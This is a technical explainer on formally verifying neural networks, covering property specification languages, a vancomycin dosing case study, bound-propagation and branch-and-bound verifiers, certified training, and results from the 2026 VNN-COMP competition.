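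The property can also describe a geometric change by a few physical parameters. For rotation, the allowed inputs are all versions of one photograph turned by an angle between, for example, −10° and 10°. The angle is then the only variable, and the verifier has to bound how each pixel varies with it. This covers changes that a small pixel ball would miss, but only for the chosen photograph.

Camera movement is harder to specify because when a camera moves sideways, near objects shift more than distant ones and hidden surfaces come into view. A single photograph doesn't contain that information, so the property needs a three-dimensional model of the scene. The proof then covers only the modelled scene and lighting, which may differ from those of a real street.

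Developers can also place an image generator, a second network that turns a physical state into a picture, in front of the network they want to verify. In one competition problem, a generator draws the view from an aircraft moving along a taxiway, and a controller steers from that picture. The combined network has four inputs: the distance from the centre line, the heading error, and two variables between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. With these inputs, engineers can write properties in physical units, such as limits on the steering command for a given position.

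For a controller, this is the most useful of the three substitutes, but the proof depends on the generator. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it leaves out wet tarmac or a low sun if the generator never draws them. The proof also doesn't show that the image generated for a position two metres off centre matches what a real camera would capture there. Developers have to support both the generator's coverage and its accuracy with tests.

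### Languages for writing properties

Most verifiers read the network from a file in the ONNX format and the property from a file in VNN-LIB, a standard language for such queries. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so its author has to negate the condition that the output should meet. For φ3, the file would give the input ranges and the condition that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If the verifier shows that no input satisfies both, it has proved the property. A reviewer should check the negation, because without it the verifier searches for an input that satisfies the property instead of one that violates it.

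*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes serious gaps in version 1.0 of the language. Version 1.0 had no precise grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants, and it had no formal definition of what a query meant. Users could not specify whether the verifier should reason about exact real numbers or the rounded arithmetic that computers use. The language also allowed only one network, with one input and one output.

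That last limit affects ordinary requirements. Checking monotonicity requires two copies of a network, so users had to merge the copies into one larger file and verify that instead of the file they deployed. Competition entrants found other workarounds. The taxiing problem above needed extra connections to carry the inputs through to the output, because the property relates the two. For a power-grid problem, the proposers built the sine and cosine calculations into the network because the language could not express them.

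VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formally defined grammar and meaning, which were checked with Agda, a program for writing and checking proofs. It also allows several networks in one query, several inputs and outputs per network, and conditions on values inside a network. Users can declare two networks identical, for example to state monotonicity properties, or identical in structure but with different parameters, for example to compare a network before and after compression.

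Each query must now declare its number types. A user who chooses the type "real" explicitly accepts that the result may be unsound for the rounded arithmetic of the deployed network. The ONNX format still has no formal definition of what a network file computes, so Roy and colleagues stress recording the versions of both ONNX and VNN-LIB. Adoption has been quick. Every problem in the main track of the 2026 competition had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, although verifiers fell back on 1.0 when they could not parse something in the 2.0 version.

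### Linking the network to the whole program

VNN-LIB describes a network on its own. The buyer usually cares about the program that contains it, and the two often use different units. Developers typically rescale sensor readings before passing them to a network, so a requirement in metres becomes a condition on numbers with no obvious meaning. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical way to connect the two proofs the "embedding gap". Their language, Vehicle, splits the work into three steps:

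1. Prove that the whole program is safe if its learned component meets some requirement in physical units.
2. Translate that requirement into a property of the network's rescaled inputs and outputs.
3. Prove that the trained network has this property.

In one example, a car drives along a straight road six metres wide in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. A proof in Agda shows that the car never leaves the road if the controller's steering output y satisfies −1.25 < y + 2p − q < 1.25 whenever the current sensor reading p and the previous reading q are both within 3.25 metres of the centre.

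The network receives positions rescaled from the range −4 to 4 metres to the range 0 to 1, so p = 8x₀ − 4 and q = 8x₁ − 4. Substitution gives −1.25 < y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4 < 1.25. Vehicle does this algebra automatically and passes the negated conditions to the verifier Marabou. In one of the resulting queries, Marabou searches for an input with 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75, which a human reviewer would struggle to recognise as coming from a rule about staying on a road.

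Vehicle also stores a digital fingerprint of the network file, and the overall proof fails if someone changes the file. Vehicle can express only properties that Marabou can check, so the network property has to be linear. It also treats the network's arithmetic as exact.

### A worked case: dosing an antibiotic

The fullest use of Vehicle so far is *Vancomycert*, a case study by Sirman, Conway and colleagues (June 2026). Every 12 hours, its network sets a dose of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The network has five inputs (drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons.

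The safety requirement is that the concentration never exceeds a limit, C_safe, however many doses the patient receives. A verifier can't prove this directly, because it involves unlimited time and exponential curves. The proof therefore needed a simpler property of a single decision that would imply the safety requirement.

In their model, a dose D raises the concentration to a peak and then wears off. The height of the peak is K × D, where K depends only on how fast the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug and on the volume it spreads through. If the concentration is c when the network N chooses a dose, it is enough that

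c + K × N(c, …) ≤ C_safe.

For a given patient, K is a constant, so the property is linear and Marabou can check it. A proof in Rocq, another proof-checking program, then shows that the property is sufficient. By the time of each new dose, all earlier doses have passed their peaks, so their combined contribution can only fall. Therefore, if one dose is safe, all later doses are too.

The property had to be adjusted because Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities, and negating "at most" produces one. Changing "at most" to "less than" avoids this, but then no dose could satisfy the property when c is already at the limit. The property was therefore split in two. When c is up to 99% of the limit, the concentration must stay strictly below C_safe. Above 99%, the network's output must be smaller than a tiny value, ε, which is treated as zero. The guarantee therefore relies on the surrounding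 software giving no drug when the output is below ε.

Sirman and colleagues describe a "significant time investment" in training the model, deriving the property and proving it, but give no figure for the hours. They expect this to make the approach less appealing to industry where no safety-critical property has to be verified. They acknowledge that Rocq accepts Vehicle's result without checking it, so a bug in the verifier could invalidate the whole proof. They trained the network on 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats them.

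The specification has other gaps. It limits overdosing but not underdosing, so a network that always gave a negligible dose would pass while the infection went untreated. The total concentration in the equations counts only doses given by the controller and omits drug already in the blood at the start, even though that drug influences the first dose. The same argument could probably be extended to include it. The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug, whereas hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections by infusion, because the gut absorbs very little of it. A clinician could spot that last problem without knowing any formal methods, which is a good reason to have one review the specification before the proof begins.

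## How a verifier proves a property of a neural network

A verifier has to cover infinitely many inputs in a finite number of steps. It can compute bounds on the network's values over a whole set of inputs, or split the problem into cases. Most current tools do both, and a network with two inputs is enough to show how.

The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. Two hidden units compute z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and each applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The output is y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), and the property to prove is y ≤ 2.5. The true maximum is 2, reached for example at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the property holds with a margin of 0.5.

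### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU unit is on when z is at least 0, and it then outputs z. When z is negative, the unit is off and outputs 0. If every unit's state is fixed, the network reduces to a linear function, which is easy to maximise. But if n units could each be on or off, there are up to 2ⁿ cases to consider. The example has four, while an ACAS Xu network, with 300 units, could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

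Many combinations of on and off units may be impossible. In a network with two inputs, each unit in the first layer is on for inputs on one side of a straight line and off for inputs on the other. Twenty lines cut a plane into at most 211 regions, so 20 such units can produce at most 211 of the roughly one million combinations. This is one reason networks with few inputs are easier to verify.

A verifier searches for a counterexample by deciding whether any allowed input produces an output that meets given linear conditions. *Reluplex* argued that this problem is NP-complete in general. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known algorithm can always find one, or rule one out, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

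The argument shows that a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not-B or C", each with three terms, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. The proof turns the formula into a network, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

- "Not x" becomes 1 − x.
- A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
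- The output is the sum of the clauses.

If the formula has m clauses, the network's output can reach m on inputs of 0 and 1 only if some choice of values satisfies every clause. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the output reaches m could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

Real networks also accept inputs between 0 and 1, so the construction has to exclude them. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that the original method fails to do this. It required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small number ε, but x = 2ε also meets that requirement. They replaced it with the condition ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) = ½, which holds only when x is 0 or 1. They also repaired a gap in the other half of the proof, so the result still holds.

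Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so a shallow design alone does not make verification easy. If the number of ReLU units is fixed, however, a verifier can solve the problem in polynomial time by solving each on/off combination of the units separately.

The difficulty of verifying a particular network depends less on the worst case than on how many units can still switch within the chosen input set and how many cases the verifier can resolve together.

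### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit can take. Suppose a layer computes z = Wx + b from inputs between l and u. Let W⁺ be the weight matrix with its negative entries replaced by 0, and W⁻ the matrix with its positive entries replaced by 0. Then

lower bound of z = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper bound of z = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

A ReLU turns the interval from l to u into the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

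In the example, z₁ and z₂ each lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is correct, but it is more than 2.5, so the property remains undecided.

The bound is loose because z₁ can equal 2 only if x₂ = 1, while z₂ can equal 2 only if x₂ = −1. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately, so it doesn't account for the inputs they share. This error compounds from layer to layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) used intervals for some of the intermediate bounds in a more precise method to save memory. The final bounds changed by less than 6 in networks with four layers, but by up to 792 in one with six.

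### CROWN: bounding each ReLU with straight lines

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which bounds the output by a linear formula in the original inputs. This keeps much of the information about shared inputs that interval bounds lose.

CROWN first needs limits l ≤ z ≤ u for each unit. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and ReLU(z) = z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and ReLU(z) = 0. When l is below 0 and u is above 0, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two lines:

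az ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where a is any number from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at z = l and z = u. Because the graph bends upwards, it never rises above that line.

To find an upper bound on the output, the verifier works backwards from the last layer. It replaces each ReLU with its upper line if its coefficient is positive, and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. It then substitutes the formula for z and repeats this for the layer before. Once only the inputs remain, it maximises the linear formula by setting each input to one end of its range.

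In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both units, so each upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding them gives

y ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The bound of 3 improves on 4 but still leaves the property undecided. It is reached at the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, where z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0. The line for z₁ is exact there, but the line for z₂ gives 1 where the ReLU outputs 0, which accounts for all the error.

A linear-programming solver can use both lower lines (a = 0 and a = 1) and the upper line, which together enclose the ReLU in a triangle. The solver would still return 3 here, because only the upper lines affect this bound. A tighter bound needs a constraint that links the two units. For example, y ≤ x₁ + 1 holds for every allowed input and gives y ≤ 2. Some verifiers search for extra constraints, called cutting planes, which can link several units.

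For deeper networks, the verifier finds the bounds l and u for each hidden unit by treating that unit as the output and running the same procedure. With m layers of n units each, the running time grows in proportion to m²n³, so CROWN runs in polynomial time. It avoids the exponential time of exact verification because it can return "undecided".

CROWN also handles smooth functions such as the sigmoid and tanh by enclosing each curve between tangents or lines that join two of its points.

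### α-CROWN: optimising the slopes

Every slope a from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, but some slopes give much better bounds than others. CROWN sets a to 1 if u is at least as large as −l, and to 0 otherwise. α-CROWN, the method in *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), instead adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step optimisation that is used to train networks.

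The slopes do not affect the bound on y ≤ 2.5, which uses only upper lines. They do matter for another true property of the same network, y ≥ x₁. With lower-line slopes a₁ and a₂,

y − x₁ ≥ a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ − x₁ = (a₁ + a₂ − 1)x₁ + (a₁ − a₂)x₂.

The smallest value of the right-hand side over the allowed inputs is −|a₁ + a₂ − 1| − |a₁ − a₂|. CROWN's rule sets both slopes to 1, which gives a bound of −1 and leaves the property undecided. Every other combination of 0 and 1 also gives −1. Gradient ascent can move both slopes to ½, which raises the bound to 0 and completes the proof.

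Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a sound bound, so the verifier can stop optimising after a few steps, even if it has not found the best ones. It can also choose slopes that tighten the limits l and u for the hidden units, which tightens the lines in later layers. A standard linear program keeps those limits fixed, so α-CROWN can sometimes produce a better bound than an exact linear-programming solver.

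### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the problem using branch and bound. It picks an undecided unit and creates two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. The unit is linear in each case, so it needs no approximation. The verifier then computes a new bound for each case and splits any case it still can't prove.

This settles the example:

| Case | Upper bound on y | Result |
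| --- | --- | --- |
| No split | x₁ + 2 ≤ 3 | Undecided, so split on z₁ |
| z₁ < 0 | z₂/2 + 1 ≤ 2 | Proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | z₁ + z₂/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3 | Undecided, so split on z₂ |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ < 0 | z₁ ≤ 2 | Proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2 | Proved |

Three final cases, or leaves, cover every allowed input, and y cannot exceed 2.5 in any of them. The verifier needed three leaves instead of four because it never had to split the case z₁ < 0. In larger networks, settling a case early can reduce the work enormously, because the verifier can skip every combination inside that case.

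If the property were y ≤ 1.9, splitting could not prove it, because y = 2 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The verifier would eventually have to find this or another counterexample, so many tools run a quick search for counterexamples before or during the proof.

The order of splitting also affects how long verification takes. One common rule estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound and picks the best. A more careful rule shortlists a few units and computes the bounds that result from splitting each one. In tests on a small image classifier, *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that the more careful rule reduced the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000 and roughly halved the running time.

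A verifier can also split the inputs directly. In the example, it could first split x₁ at 0. The half with x₁ ≤ 0 has a bound of 4/3, which proves the property there. Splitting the other half at x₂ = 0 gives two pieces with bounds of exactly 2.5, so this proof also needs three pieces but has a smaller margin. Halving the inputs could never prove y ≤ 2, although it is true, because z₂ can be positive or negative inside even a tiny square at the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, and the bound stays slightly above 2. Splitting on the ReLU units proves y ≤ 2 with the same three leaves as before.

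Input splitting works well when a network has few inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, explains that a graphics processor (GPU) can handle tens of thousands of these smaller boxes at once. Input splitting works poorly for images because they have too many inputs. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

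### β-CROWN: using the splits in the bounds

Splitting every unit does not always finish a proof if the verifier bounds each case over the whole input set. The property y ≥ x₁ shows why. Suppose a verifier keeps its slopes at 0 or 1 and relies on splitting. Once it has split both units, y − x₁ equals:

- x₁ when both units are on
- x₂ when only the first is on
- −x₂ when only the second is on
- −x₁ when both are off.

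Each expression is at least 0 in the region where its case applies, but it can fall to −1 over the full range of inputs. All four cases are still undecided when the verifier has no units left to split. Xu and colleagues pointed out that this makes plain bound propagation with ReLU splitting incomplete, and they used a linear-programming solver when necessary to decide the remaining cases.

Wang and colleagues avoided the solver by adding each split to the bound with a multiplier β of at least 0. When both units are on, z₁ and z₂ are at least 0, so subtracting multiples of them can only lower the value:

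x₁ ≥ x₁ − β₁z₁ − β₂z₂.

If both multipliers are ½, the right-hand side is x₁ − (z₁ + z₂)/2 = 0, which proves the case. The other three cases work the same way with suitable signs. As with the slopes, any allowed multipliers give a sound bound, and gradient ascent can adjust them to tighten the bound.

Multipliers can also expose impossible cases. Suppose x₁ can only lie between −1 and −0.5. Each unit can still be on for some inputs, but not both at once, since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ is negative. In the case where both are on, the upper bound on y is

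2x₁ + β(z₁ + z₂) = (2 + 2β)x₁ ≤ −(1 + β).

This bound falls without limit as β grows, so no real output could satisfy it for every β. The case therefore contains no inputs, and the verifier can discard it. Wang and colleagues' proof that their combination of β-CROWN and ReLU splitting is sound and complete relies on discarding such empty cases.

This approach is faster because a GPU can update bounds for many cases at once. On the image classifier mentioned above, an older method that solved linear programs examined about 1,000 branches per property on average and took nearly 2,400 seconds. β-CROWN with the same splitting rule examined about 510,000 branches in 226 seconds. Part of the difference comes from hardware, since the older method ran on CPUs, but the comparison still shows why verifiers now tend to compute quick bounds on many cases rather than slow bounds on a few.

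α,β-CROWN, the verifier that grew out of this work, combines these methods. According to Ladner and colleagues, it also uses cutting planes, and for smaller networks it can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

### SMT and mixed-integer solvers

Mixed-integer programming handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each undecided ReLU, the verifier adds a variable b that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). If r is the unit's output, four constraints describe the ReLU exactly:

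r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ ub, r ≤ z − l(1 − b).

The constraints force r = z when b = 1 and r = 0 when b = 0. The example needs two variables like b. The solver finds that the maximum value of y is 2, which proves the property.

These solvers first let b take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating b then gives r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line CROWN uses. Tight values of l and u therefore help both methods, and α,β-CROWN computes them by bound propagation before it calls the solver. Some of these solvers need a commercial licence, and a provider may have to include its cost in the price of the service.

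Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines logical search with a solver for arithmetic. The SMT solver Reluplex adapts the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It stores each ReLU unit's input z and output r as separate variables and at first allows values that violate r = max(0, z).

In the example, the solver looks for an input with y above 2.5. It might try r₁ = r₂ = 1.3 while z₁ and z₂ are still 0. To repair the mismatch, it could set z₁ and z₂ to 1.3, but then x₁ would also have to be 1.3, which is outside its range. The solver tries other repairs and splits a unit into on and off cases only if repairs to that unit keep failing. If every branch leads to a contradiction, the solver has proved the property.

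Newer solvers run this search differently. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that Marabou 2.0 measures the total mismatch across all ReLUs and tries to reduce it to zero. NeuralSAT records impossible combinations of on and off units and skips every later case that contains one.

### Reachable sets

Another family of methods computes a set that contains every value the network could produce, then checks whether the whole set satisfies the property.

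A zonotope is a set with a centre c and several directions, or generators, along which a point can move:

{c + Gε, where each εᵢ lies between −1 and 1}.

Each column of G is one generator. Linear layers transform a zonotope exactly, so it preserves the dependencies between values computed from the same inputs. In the example, x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, so z₁ = ε₁ + ε₂ and z₂ = ε₁ − ε₂.

A ReLU that may be on or off needs an approximation. The verifier replaces it with a linear formula and adds a generator to cover the error. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) differs from z/2 by between 0 and 1, so

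ReLU(z₁) becomes z₁/2 + ½ + ε₃/2

ReLU(z₂) becomes z₂/2 + ½ + ε₄/2.

The output is then ε₁ + 1 + ε₃/2 + ε₄/2, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit matches CROWN's, so the property is again undecided. The lower limit is looser than the 0 from simple intervals, so the more elaborate method isn't always tighter.

Star sets are similar, but they can also place linear constraints on the amounts of movement. This lets a verifier split a set exactly where a ReLU switches. The example produces four star sets, one for each combination of on and off, and together they give the exact output range of 0 to 2. But the number of sets can double with each undecided unit, so the verifier nnenum starts with zonotopes, which are fast but coarse, and changes to a form of star set when it needs more precision.

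Zonotopes can also compare two runs of a network, which global robustness requires. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) tracks one zonotope for each run and a third for the difference between them. A linear layer computes Wx + b, so if its two inputs differ by Δ, its outputs differ by WΔ because b cancels. Bounding this difference directly gives a tighter result than subtracting two separately computed output ranges.

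### Certified training

Developers can also make a network easier to verify by using certified training. Like ordinary training, it rewards correct answers on the training examples, but it also penalises the network when a verifier's bounds fail to prove the desired property around those examples.

For a classifier, let mⱼ(x) be the score of the correct class minus the score of another class j. The classifier is right as long as every mⱼ is positive. At each training step, the software computes a lower bound Lⱼ on mⱼ over all inputs within a set distance of the example. It then uses these bounds in the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

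total loss = (1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ)).

The weight κ sets the balance between ordinary performance and provable robustness. Developers often start with a tiny distance and increase it during training. Training repeats the calculation many times, so it needs bounds that are quick to compute, and intervals are a common choice.

Without this kind of training, a network can be hard to verify even if it withstands attacks. Wang and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained on deliberately altered images but not on verification bounds. A basic form of CROWN proved robustness for only 1% of test images, while β-CROWN with branch and bound proved it for 70.5%. Attacks had already shown that the true figure could be no higher than 76.5%. Certified training aims to let methods that need less computation prove much more.

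The example shows why this usually reduces accuracy. A penalty on the interval bound of 4 would push training to remove x₂ from the hidden units, because its opposite signs there make the bound loose. If both units used only x₁, the output would be 2ReLU(x₁), and the interval bound would be 2, the exact maximum. But the new network would ignore x₂, so its output at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 would be 0 instead of the original 1. If x₂ carried useful information, the new network would be less accurate.

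Requiring robustness can itself reduce accuracy. If two examples with different correct labels lie closer together than twice the required distance, no classifier can be both correct and robust on both. The rest of the loss comes from the verifier, because the training penalty also discourages functions that are robust but have loose bounds. Tighter bounds could reduce only the loss that comes from the verifier.

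A provider that receives only a finished model cannot apply certified training without retraining the model. A client who agrees to the retraining should repeat the ordinary acceptance tests on the new network.

### Choosing a method

The number of inputs and the kind of property are the best guides to where to start:

| Problem | Method to try first |
| --- | --- |
| Few physical inputs, if-then bound | Bound propagation with input splitting |
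| Image classifier, local robustness | α,β-CROWN with ReLU splitting |
| Small network that bound propagation leaves undecided | Mixed-integer or SMT solver |
| All outputs needed as a set, such as for a controller that runs repeatedly | Zonotopes or star sets |
| Two runs of one network | Differential zonotopes, or a verifier that accepts two copies |
| Bounds inside a training loop | Intervals or another cheap relaxation |

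It usually makes sense to start with bounds that are quick to compute and a search for counterexamples. If those bounds prove the property, a more precise method would only add computing time, because both proofs are equally valid. Fewer methods work for networks with smooth activation functions, since Reluplex and the mixed-integer formulas above rely on each unit having two linear pieces.

### What to do with an undecided result

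A report should count undecided properties separately from those the verifier proved or refuted. Leaving them out would inflate the success rate.

The client should first ask for the best bound the verifier reached. Branch and bound produces a sound bound even if it stops early, and that bound may be enough. If the verifier in the example had stopped after the first split, it would still have proved y ≤ 3. An engineer who chose a limit of 2.5 to leave a generous margin might be able to accept 3, provided the requirement is changed openly and for a good reason.

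If a verifier runs out of time while its bounds are still improving, a longer run or a different splitting rule may finish the proof. Once the bounds stop improving, a different method is more likely to help. A stronger search for counterexamples should run alongside either attempt, because the property may be false.

The verifier may also leave only part of the input set undecided. In the example, the first split proves the property whenever x₁ + x₂ is negative. Software around the network could check that sum and use a conventional fallback when it is zero or positive. This works only if the fallback is safe and the system can operate without the network in those conditions.

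If none of this works, the developer can retrain the network with certified training or replace it with a smaller one. Extra testing can support a decision to use the network anyway, but the safety case should then present that evidence as testing and list the property as unproved.

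## How large a network can be verified today

Whether current tools can verify a network depends on the property being proved as much as on the network, so there is no single size limit. These tools have proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but they leave many properties undecided on networks with about 70,000.

### The 2026 competition

The best public evidence comes from VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition. Each task, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a group of related instances. For the 2026 round, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Ten tools ran on a machine with one 24 GB GPU, and the other three ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

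A tool earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and scored nothing if it left the property undecided. Speed earned no extra points, but the time limits were tight. Most benchmarks allowed six hours or less in total, which left 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property and 20 seconds for each property in a sentence-classification benchmark.

The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, an AI-written tool, came second with 3,108. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on nine of the benchmarks:

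| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
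| Tiny ImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 (images) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

### Why 94% is not a general success rate

These problems were chosen, adjusted and filtered for a competition. Research groups, some of which also enter tools, propose the benchmarks, and a benchmark joins the regular track if at least half the participants vote for it.

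Some choices make the set harder. The group that proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark left out images that plain CROWN could verify, and a new benchmark of image classifiers includes 18 properties (out of 60) that α,β-CROWN had already failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. The proposers of an object-detection benchmark made theirs easier by replacing the main part of the YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network. These choices push the rate in both directions, so there is no simple way to correct for them.

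A verifier can settle a property by refuting it, as α,β-CROWN did with all 36 properties it settled on the traffic-sign networks. Clients usually want proofs, which tend to be harder to obtain because a single bad input is enough to refute a property.

Expertise matters too, because most teams tune their tools. The organisers also ran SuperSimple, a basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. Its developer meant it to show what a non-expert could achieve with modest computing power. It settled 46% of the instances, but almost a third of all instances come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny. Without safeNLP, SuperSimple's rate drops to 32%, while α,β-CROWN's drops only to 91%.

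Totals from different years are hard to compare because the benchmarks change. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 instances in a regular track of 16 benchmarks. Its total rose to 3,164 in 2026, mostly because eight benchmarks joined the regular track. Seven of them, including VGG16 and the vision transformers, had been in the secondary "extended" track the year before. On the 16 benchmarks common to both years, α,β-CROWN settled 2,615 instances in 2026, 40 more than in 2025, and proposers had revised some of those benchmarks. NeuralSAT's total rose from 2,437 to 2,637, although both reports list the same version of that verifier.

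ACAS Xu shows long-term progress more clearly. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within the time limit.

### Why parameter count misleads

The benchmark for VGG16, an image classifier, has 18 properties, which cover changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of them in 9 to 26 seconds each and the other three in about 18 minutes each. PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved only the 15 quick ones, and Vibecheck proved one more. The published results identify the properties only by number, so they do not show whether the slow ones were those that allow every pixel to change. The benchmark's description also omits how far each pixel may change, which matters as much as how many pixels change.

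A network this large can be manageable because a small change to the input affects few units at first. VGG16's first layer applies 64 filters to patches of 3 by 3 pixels, so changing one pixel can affect at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million units. The effect spreads in later layers, but many units may still be certain to stay on or off. The first layer has fewer than 1,800 parameters because it reuses its weights across the whole picture, so parameter count is a poor guide even to the number of units.

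The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and α,β-CROWN usually took less than eight seconds for each. Many parameters are zero because the proposer combined separate calculations into one fully connected network to suit the available tools.

The two vision transformers are about 1,900 times smaller than VGG16 but much harder to verify. They classify small colour pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and the properties allow each pixel value to change by 1/255 of its range. Their designers had already simplified them by using only two or three layers and replacing the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation. After training, batch normalisation applies a fixed linear formula, whereas layer normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the input, which is harder to bound. As mentioned earlier, both classifiers are only about 60% accurate.

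α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 transformer properties. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as proved, typically in about a second each. That result needs caution, because the proposers had removed images for which an attack found a counterexample. A faulty tool that answered "proved" every time would probably also have scored 200, and Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

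### What makes a network hard to verify

The number of inputs matters because input splitting is practical only when there are few of them. Having many inputs hinders proofs more than refutations. In the extended track, for example, α,β-CROWN refuted all six properties of a network with 1.2 million inputs.

The size of the input set can matter even more. If a ReLU unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, CROWN's upper line exceeds the true output by at most

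−ul/(u − l), at z = 0.

For limits of −2 and 2, the error is 1. Halving the range of every input around the same centre changes the limits to −1 and 1 and halves the error. It also makes more units always on or off, which removes their error.

MetaRoom shows how small the set of inputs may have to be for verification to succeed. Its networks recognise objects as a camera moves, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 properties, but the allowed movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera moves much further than that between frames.

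The networks verified for global robustness, which covers the whole input space, are much smaller. Athavale and colleagues note that tools for local robustness handle thousands of units, while earlier work on global robustness reached only 15 ReLUs. Their method handles a network with 500 ReLUs, or one with six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. They achieved this partly by weakening the property so that two nearby inputs need the same label only if the network is confident about both.

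The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates the effect of undecided units by using software that adds more of them to a network without changing the function it computes. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 instances, a mix of original and rewritten networks, while PyRAT settled 94 and NNV 57. The rewritten networks had three times the usual time limit.

Bounds get looser as a network gets deeper. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the error from interval bounds can grow roughly as ρᵏ over k layers, where ρ measures how much a layer would stretch its input if all its weights were positive. If ρ is 3, six layers multiply the error by about 700. CROWN reduces this growth but does not eliminate it.

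The type of nonlinearity matters because splitting makes a ReLU linear, but not every other function. A transformer multiplies computed values together and applies softmax, and both operations stay nonlinear however often the verifier splits them. This doesn't always prevent a proof. On power-grid networks that include sines, cosines and sigmoids, α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 properties, while PyRAT settled only 40.

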